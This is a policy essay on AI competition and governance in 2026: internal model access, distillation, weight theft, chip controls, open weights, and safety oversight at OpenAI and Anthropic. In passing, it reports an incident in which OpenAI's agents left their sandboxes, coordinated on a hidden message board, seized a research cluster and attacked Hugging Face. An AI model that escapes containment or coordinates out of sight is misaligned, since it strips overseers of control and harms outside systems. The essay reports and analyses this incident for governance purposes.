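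Most Anthropic staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview by late February, more than three months before the public had Fable 5. If such a model made research 20% faster than the best public model did, three months of private use would add about 18 days of progress. Frontier rivals have their own internal models, so Anthropic's lead over them might grow by less. But smaller developers and outside safety researchers would fall the full 18 days further behind.

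Restricting access to the strongest models may widen the gap between the companies that have them and everyone else. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report fears that the two companies' strongest internal models might be too dangerous ever to release. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse, but the companies could still build on them.

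None of the 2026 cases clearly shows an access limit slowing development as well as release:

- Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ready two months later.
- The June export controls could have slowed research, because they barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its two newest models for more than two weeks. Anthropic's accounts of the episode mention no such effect, and its American employees could lawfully continue.
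- The GPT-5.6 preview did not stop OpenAI's internal testing. On 8 July, the day before the full launch, the agents that later attacked Hugging Face set up their message board.
- The reported request to pause work on encryption comes closest, since it concerned research. But it covered only one subject, the NSA disputes it and nobody outside knows who complied.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models. This could mean that the agency delays their training or only their release. OpenAI's training pauses that summer had other causes.

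### Should a model be public before it helps to build the next one?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes linking research to release. He supports Amodei's proposed waiting period, but would require the new model to be available to the public throughout, for at least 90 days. Brinton made a similar proposal a week earlier.

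The two rules differ most when a company delays a release. Suppose both set a wait of 90 days and a company finishes training on day 0:

| When the public receives the model | Research use allowed under Amodei's rule | Research use allowed under Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 150 |
| Never | Day 90 | Never |

Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used Fable 5 to build a successor until 7 September, or 29 September if the June suspension had restarted the waiting period. It could never have used Mythos Preview for that purpose.

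Patel's main argument is that letting a powerful model help design its successor is more dangerous than releasing it. Someone might jailbreak a released model and do harm, but a model that helps design its successor could pass its faults on to something stronger. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the conclusion that a company should take the "lower-stakes risk" first and, if it cannot do so safely, should not take the greater one. Public use would also expose faults that the company's staff had missed, in time to correct them. Brinton adds that release would let people outside the companies see how fast AI was advancing and let developers keep their revenue.

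The main objection is that the rule would reward hasty releases. Amodei's version lets a company test a model for the whole 90 days without delaying its successor. Under Patel's, each day of testing before release delays the successor by a day, so a company under pressure would test less. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April to start the clock, attackers would have received it at the same time as defenders.

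Patel can reply that a company unsure of its safeguards would have to keep the model out of research too. That reply is only partly convincing, because the risks of releasing a model and of using it for research differ in kind. A model might be too good at hacking to be safe in criminals' hands, yet behave reliably for its developer's staff. Another might serve millions of customers without trouble but sabotage AI research, a task few customers would give it.

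A law would also have to specify whether releasing Fable 5 counts as releasing the underlying model. If it did, the public would test that model with its safeguards on, while Anthropic's researchers could use it with fewer. If it did not, Anthropic would have to remove those safeguards for everyone before using the model in research. A workable law would probably have to count the safer public version as a release and require separate tests of the version staff use.

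Requiring a minimum period of testing before release would reduce the incentive to hurry, provided that someone the company does not control judged the tests. Patel's rule would also make the government's existing restrictions much more powerful. Under it, the 13 days that officials added to GPT-5.6's release would also have delayed OpenAI's use of the model to build a successor by 13 days. An official who could block a release indefinitely could also keep the model out of that research, which is a strong reason to make the grounds for blocking a release public.

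## Can developers keep their capabilities from reaching rivals?

Limits on who may use a model preserve its developer's lead only if rivals cannot get the same abilities another way. A rival has four main ways to get them. It can train its own model on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's weights or research secrets, buy the chips to build a similar model, or start from another developer's open-weight model.

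### Distillation

A company distils a rival's model by sending it many requests and training its own model on the replies. It can also use the rival's model to write practice tasks for its own model or grade its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers and false accounts.

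Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic described a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* repeats Anthropic's counts but notes that nobody has independently verified them.

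The US government made a broader accusation in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged in a joint advisory that distillation was "the critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. They also alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so any such data probably influenced only the last stages of training. Some of the agencies' details look wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

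Several researchers doubt that copying explains Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder, also thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Moonshot says new designs and training methods let it get about 2.5 times as much from its computing power as it had with Kimi K2.

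Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a tentative estimate between these views. Distillation probably lets a developer come close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. It takes little data, since about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models learn much less from distillation than large ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, while models trained on its outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A follower also has to run its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and copying alone will not take it past the leader.

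Developers try to prevent copying by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, checking customers' identities and warning one another. They can also change what a model's replies reveal, with mixed results. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine such defences against a simulated copier who made no attempt to get round them. The only one that made much difference was withholding the stronger model's reasoning, which cut the copy's score on mathematics problems from 68% to 31% but did not harm its programming. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, where they rewrote the reasoning to make it much less useful for training while keeping the answers correct. Their rewriting could also leave a detectable signature in any model trained on the text.

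A signature could help a developer prove copying, but the law then offers limited recourse. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Rivals can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. The surest defence is to keep the model private, but then the developer earns nothing from selling it.

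### Theft of weights and research secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, and can take one that the developer has never released. The thief needs no training run, only enough chips to use the model. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually keep out:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
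3. Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations

Anthropic uses its own scale. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections should stop most criminal groups but not a state that specifically targeted the company. Those protections correspond roughly to the third level. Anthropic's current policy recommends protection against hostile states but does not promise it. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended the fourth level for a model that could fully automate AI research.

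The July 2026 incident at OpenAI gives some support to the AI Futures Project's view that American companies cannot yet keep out state-backed hackers. OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents controlled a research cluster, even though the agents, unlike a spy, were not trying to stay hidden for months. But the agents started from inside OpenAI's systems, so the incident doesn't show how easily an outsider could break in.

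Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because employees remember them and can change jobs. Sometimes a rival needs only to learn that an idea works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI notes that leading companies also learn from their rivals' published work. A developer that stops publishing may therefore only slow its followers, and may lose some outside scrutiny of its methods.

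### Advanced chips

Chips also affect the other routes, because a company needs them to train on another model's outputs, run stolen weights or improve an open model.

In early December 2026, the US government still allowed Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case. These chips are one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Trump administration had overturned a long-standing agreement between both parties to keep the most advanced chips from China (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Enforcement has also been uneven. By June 2026, the Commerce Department had gone eight months without adding anyone to its list of restricted foreign companies, the longest gap in over a decade. Malay Mail reported that a government committee had approved new listings but the department had not published them (2026,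 *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*). The department tightened the rules again in November.

Congress is trying to make the controls stricter and harder for a president to relax. Three bills cover different parts of the supply chain, according to *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, which Rocco wrote for an advocacy group that supports the bills.

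| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Require security mechanisms that help to detect smuggled chips |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on the machines that make advanced chips, including those from foreign suppliers |

The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt the same restrictions as the United States. If they refused, the United States would extend its own restrictions to equipment from those countries, according to ModernAction's *MATCH Act*. This matters most to the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are essential for making the best chips.

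Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills in August. But by 9 December all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips reaching China illegally. US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped divert Nvidia's technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

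Nobody outside the trade knows how many chips smugglers move, but Interconnects has heard that Chinese developers get a meaningful amount of computing power by evading export controls. These developers also have fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their chips for training. Meituan claims to have trained a strong model entirely on Chinese-made processors, which suggests that domestic chips are becoming a real alternative. Epoch AI still thinks China is unlikely to close much of the gap within two or three years, because it cannot quickly make enough chips.

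The shortage is large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Export controls are only part of the reason, since the American companies have also raised far more money.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can still be only months behind. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability fivefold each year, and followers learn of them immediately. The developer would then match today's best model in about 17 months. If distillation made its chips three times as effective, it would need nine months, and if it made them five times as effective, five months. The last two figures are close to most published estimates of China's lag. The calculation leaves out Chinese developers' own inventions, so it probably overstates the effect of distillation. But it shows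 why a leader gains more from chip controls if it can also prevent copying.

### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals can obtain the model's abilities without false accounts or smuggled chips. They can study the model, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

The main control is therefore the developer's decision whether to release a model openly. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese developers have become more open. In the week that Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. Interconnects also reports that the White House once considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Such a rule might keep those models out of American businesses, but it would not stop hackers or foreign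 developers from downloading them.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months. The table gives the latest measurements from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose results Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Ability tested | Delay behind closed models |
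|---|---|---|
| October (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| September (Epoch AI) | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| August (AI Security Institute) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| May (Epoch AI) | General ability | 4 months |

An earlier Epoch AI estimate put open models three months behind overall, so the gap has not closed steadily. The measured delay varies more with the choice of test than between these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. The public results therefore probably understate the delay somewhat.

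### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights argue that secrecy is also dangerous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a letter that 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, had signed by early August. OpenAI signed later than most. The signers write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few companies control all the best models, a breach or fault at one of them could affect everybody who depends on it.

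Open models let independent researchers look for weaknesses and build safeguards without the developer's permission. They also give customers an alternative when a closed developer raises its prices or suddenly has to cut off access, which happened to Fable 5 users in June. The signers also defend distillation as a normal way to improve and test models, and ask lawmakers not to confuse it with theft.

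Lambert also argues that restricting open models in the United States would put defenders at a disadvantage. American security teams would have to use closed models that refuse some legitimate work, while attackers could still use Chinese open models without such limits. This is a strong objection to a national ban but a weaker argument for releasing the very best model, because attackers would get its new abilities on the same day as defenders. Lambert himself thinks it safest for the strongest models to stay closed for several months before open ones catch up, a delay he calls a "natural buffer".

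Anthropic did not sign the letter. In its reply, it denied that it had ever sought a ban on open weights but repeated its fear that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The two sides disagree less about today's open models than about future ones. Outsiders with enough access can find a dangerous flaw in an open or a closed model. The developer of a closed model can then fix the flaw for all users, but copies of an open model will remain in use with it.

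### Do these controls calm the race?

In the game-theory model described earlier, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest rivals, and export controls on China don't widen either company's lead over the other, because both can buy the best American chips. Even if Chinese developers fell two years behind, Anthropic would still lose ground to OpenAI by slowing down alone. Export controls therefore make a slowdown safer for the United States as a whole, but they don't give either company a reason to begin one.

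There is also little evidence that a company with a lead uses it to slow down. In April 2026, Anthropic used its lead in hacking ability to help defenders, but it had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ready about two months later. Companies may become more tempted to exploit a lead as AI does more of the research. A leader also has more reason to hurry if it expects its advantage to disappear in two or three years, when China makes enough chips of its own.

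Rivals also react to these limits. In July, China's government condemned the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Martindale reported that in September it threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Such statements are easy to make, and China wanted its own chip industry long before the current controls. But the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips even when foreign ones are better. The MATCH Act is meant to slow the growth of China's chip industry by denying it chipmaking machines. If it doesn't, the United States will have lost both the sales and a concession it could have offered in return for a joint slowdown.

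Open release also changes the incentives. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and Interconnects agrees. A cheap open model that is nearly as good reduces the reward for winning the race because it limits what the leaders can charge. They then have less profit to invest in the next model, and investors are less eager to fund it. But the leader also has less time before others catch up, and a strong rival can cause panic. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

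Protecting model weights from theft is the control least likely to make the race worse. It gives other governments less cause for alarm than a ban on chips, because it denies rivals nothing they could openly claim a right to. It also keeps a developer from losing its lead in a single break-in. The work is expensive and can slow research, so companies in close competition tend to put it off. Requiring every frontier developer to meet the same security level would keep the careful ones from being put at a disadvantage.

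## Can safety decisions be separated from commercial ones inside a company?

Security rules and access limits still leave many judgments to the developer. Someone there must decide whether a test result is worrying, whether to delay a launch while researchers investigate, and how many chips to give them. If that person is also responsible for revenue, caution conflicts with their own interests. Structural separation gives these decisions to people who don't have that conflict.

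A company can separate several things, though commercial pressure can find a way back into each.

| What to separate | What separation would mean | How commercial pressure could return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Different people build a model and judge its safety | Reviewers may hope for a job on a product team |
| Reporting lines | The head of safety answers to the board | Executives may choose what the board sees |
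| Budget | The board sets safety spending, and managers cannot cut it | Spending on everything else may grow much faster |
| Computing power | Safety research has its own share of the chips | Managers may borrow the chips before a launch, or label other work as safety |
| Pay | Bonuses do not depend on launches or the share price | Staff may already own shares |
| Power to stop a release | A body outside management can refuse | It may not hear of a problem in time, or may fear the consequences of acting |

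Safety decisions are hard to separate from commercial ones when AI companies give staff so much of their pay in shares. Suppose a safety reviewer owns $2 million of stock and expects a delayed launch to lower its price by 3%. Recommending the delay would cost the reviewer $60,000.

### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially banks and insurers, divide the work of managing risk into three "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version of the model in 2020. At an AI developer, it might work like this:

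1. Operating teams manage the risks of their own work. The researchers who train a model also test it and keep it contained.
2. Risk oversight staff set the rules and challenge the operating teams' judgments. A safety team might decide which tests a model must pass and reject a weak result.
3. Internal auditors check that the other two groups do what they are supposed to do. They report to the board, so the managers they criticise cannot bury their findings.

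OpenAI's failure in July 2026 shows what each group could contribute. The researchers running the hacking test would have listed every way agents could leave their sandboxes or contact one another. Oversight staff would have reviewed that list and collected reports of odd behavior from every team. Internal auditors would have picked a few of those reports and traced what happened to them. An auditor who followed up on the message-board sighting of late May might have found in June that nobody had acted on it.

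The model has weaknesses when applied to AI. Oversight staff need to understand a new system almost as well as its builders do, and few people can. Internal auditors often plan their work a year ahead, while a developer may now produce several models in that time. All three groups work for the company, so their independence depends on the board.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

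In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Its independent directors owned no shares in the company, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. On 17 November, the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

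*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review found that OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The dismissal therefore did not test a safety veto, but a board that stopped an important release could face the same resistance from staff and investors. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the company without those groups. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so the crisis threatened their own money.

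### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, reported at the time that the team never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

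The promise was weaker than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of whatever OpenAI acquired later. If the company's total tripled every year, the promised amount would fall from 20% of it to under 7% after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI also did not make clear whether the team could use all the computing power at once or had to spread it over the four years.

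Enforcement was the larger problem. The team had to request chips from managers who also supplied the product teams, and no outsider could check what it received. Sutskever had also lost his board seat after voting to dismiss Altman, so the team no longer had a leader on the board.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

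The committee gained stronger legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The committee belongs to the foundation and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

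Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter is an exception because he serves only on the foundation's board. So is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined it in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

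The foundation also gains from commercial success. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A 26% stake would be worth about $364 billion at that price. If halting a release cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would have about $18 billion less for its charitable work. The money isn't the directors' own, but they could sincerely regard the loss as a reason not to intervene.

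The committee also depends on others to tell it about problems. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release it. The committee can overrule that decision, but this veto is of little use if executives don't pass on safety warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

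There is no public record of the committee blocking a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after determining that the model might have reached the highest risk threshold for cyberattacks. The committee may have had good reasons to allow the release, but without a published account, outsiders can't tell whether it reviewed the decision carefully or approved it as a formality.

The arrangement might not last either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price. But in September, Altman postponed the share sale until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

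### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that public benefit status protects directors from shareholder lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. The status doesn't force them to do so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, exists partly for that purpose.

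According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. In October, the four sitting trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is mainly an AI safety researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

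Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid conflict with the company's managers. Barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave the trust would remove that reason.

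#### Who controls the board?

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for the share sale, the founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which lets them elect the three directors the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

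The trust has four of the board's seven seats, but in a dispute it can count on only three, the same number as the founders. If the trust picks someone for the fourth seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The employees may therefore decide who casts the seventh vote, which fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

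It is hard to predict which side employees would take. OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's staff also own shares. However, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the July statement on pacing on its first evening, a much larger proportion than at OpenAI or Google.

For much of 2026, the trust didn't use even the power it had. A director elected by the trust resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in late October, so the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors. The LessWrong user loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie under the rules in force before the share sale. He would therefore have decided any split between the trust's directors and the other three.

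The founders' special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, but the trust's share has no end date. The trust should therefore become more powerful as founders leave. That could take decades, and the most dangerous decisions may come much sooner.

#### Could the trust stop a release?

The trust has no clear power to stop a release directly. The trustees could press the directors they elected, or replace them and wait for the new board to instruct management. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to leave such a decision to the board. However, two directors elected by the trust form a safety and risk committee.

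The trust may have stronger powers than the public knows. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported shortly before the filing that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. These actions don't obviously include ordinary product launches.

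Investors have also had a way to end the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a check on the trustees in the original design, which a large majority of stockholders could use. The required majority was to grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a large majority of investors could still end the trust.

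| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints its members?** | The foundation's board | The existing trustees |
| **Who can remove them?** | The foundation's board | The trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague, and investors could end the trust as of June 2026 |
| **What does it learn?** | What managers report about major models | Advance notice of some major actions, and whatever managers bring to it for advice |
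| **What can it do?** | Require safety changes or halt a release | Elect and remove four of seven directors |
| **Has it stopped a release?** | No public case | No public case |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and delayed a training run in November, but it presented both as company decisions and did not credit the trust. The lack of a public veto is only weak evidence that the two bodies are powerless, because managers may drop a plan when they expect an objection, and no outsider would hear of it.

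Even a fully independent body might approve a risky launch. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing mainly that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. A trustee with no shares could find that argument as convincing as a founder with billions, because it rests on the fear of a worse rival and not on the wish for profit. Business and safety also overlap unusually closely at Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that its core plan was to have AI build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

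### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control for frontier developers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
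2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. But its internal team mainly checks existing controls, which is closer to auditing than to risk oversight. The four layers don't clearly give anyone the job of setting limits that the operating teams must follow, or the power to stop a release.

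Committees described as independent are also less independent at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director on its committee. OpenAI's committee is better protected because it belongs to a separate foundation.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that it mentions no penalties and that companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, called this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter requirements, but that does not invalidate her question.

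Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". It allows for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

By early December, there was some evidence that the companies were complying with the Accord, but little that the Accord had caused them to. Anthropic and OpenAI both took on outside assessors in the autumn, but Amodei had committed Anthropic to this before the signing, and Altman had promised to match him. OpenAI's safety committee, which is more than two years old, also predates the Accord. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. The most useful evidence will be whether Google, Meta and xAI meet that deadline, because they had promised less before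 the signing.

### Which research counts as safety?

Giving safety staff their own chips would help only if the staff used them for safety work. Outsiders would find this hard to judge because much safety research also makes models more capable.

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times. A second program learned to predict their choices and rewarded the robot for movements it predicted they would prefer. The researchers saw this as safety work because it let people convey a goal they couldn't write as a formula.

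OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. In 2022, its testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success intensified the race. Reading all of the project's code in 2017 would not have shown whether to count it as safety or capability research.

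Current work has the same problem. A tool that catches an agent cheating on its practice tasks makes the agent more honest, but also more useful to customers. Asking about the researchers' motives wouldn't separate safety work from commercial work, because a sincere safety researcher can make a commercially valuable discovery. A company also knows far more about its own projects than any regulator does and can describe them however suits it.

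### A minimum share for published safety research

The AI Futures Project proposes a 25% minimum for published safety research, which largely avoids the question because auditors would check whether the company had published the work, not what it was for. A company could also meet the minimum by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits.

Requiring publication removes the reward for cheating by using safety chips for commercial research. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million in computing power and would give a company an advantage worth $30 million if its rivals never learned of it. The company would gain $20 million by running the experiment in secret. If it has to publish, its rivals can copy the idea, and perhaps only $6 million of the advantage survives as a short head start, so the company would lose $4 million. A real safety experiment has no such secret value, so the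 company loses less by publishing it.

The group would introduce the rule gradually:

1. Start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capability research.
2. Require companies to publish all results and code from this work, except for approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design.
3. Let safety researchers ask outside auditors to keep more material secret in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress in capability became public.
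4. Adjust the rules until the work produces useful safety results without much progress in capability, and then raise the minimum to about 25%.

The final figure is ambitious. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 chips, only 4,000 were used for research that did not improve capabilities. A 25% minimum would raise that to 25,000, more than six times as many. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 promise, the commitment would also grow with the company, because the share would apply to all the chips the company owned at any given time.

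The required safety research would also improve capabilities somewhat. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research on 25% of the chips would improve capabilities as much as using another 5% directly for capability research. In the example, that would add the equivalent of 5,000 chips to the 5,000 that the customer and safety minimums together leave for capability research. The total of 10,000 is still less than the 15,000 left under the customer rule alone. But if the side effects were twice as large as the group assumes, the safety minimum would not slow capabilities any more than the customer rule alone, though the company would still do a great deal of safety research.

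Publication has its own drawbacks. Chinese developers could read the results too, which would shorten the American lead that a domestic slowdown depends on. Some safety findings, such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish before developers had fixed the problem. Larger companies could benefit more from a published idea because they have more chips to use it on. The exceptions to the rule address some of these problems, but each one brings back some of the judgment that the rule was meant to avoid.

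The group's alternative is to keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that it was about safety, estimate how much it would improve the company's main models, and adjust the minimum to compensate. This would protect secrets better, but auditors would have to estimate a discovery's value before anyone had used it. The publication rule is simpler and seems better to try first, particularly at 5%, where mistakes would do little harm.

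### What a separate safety team can lose

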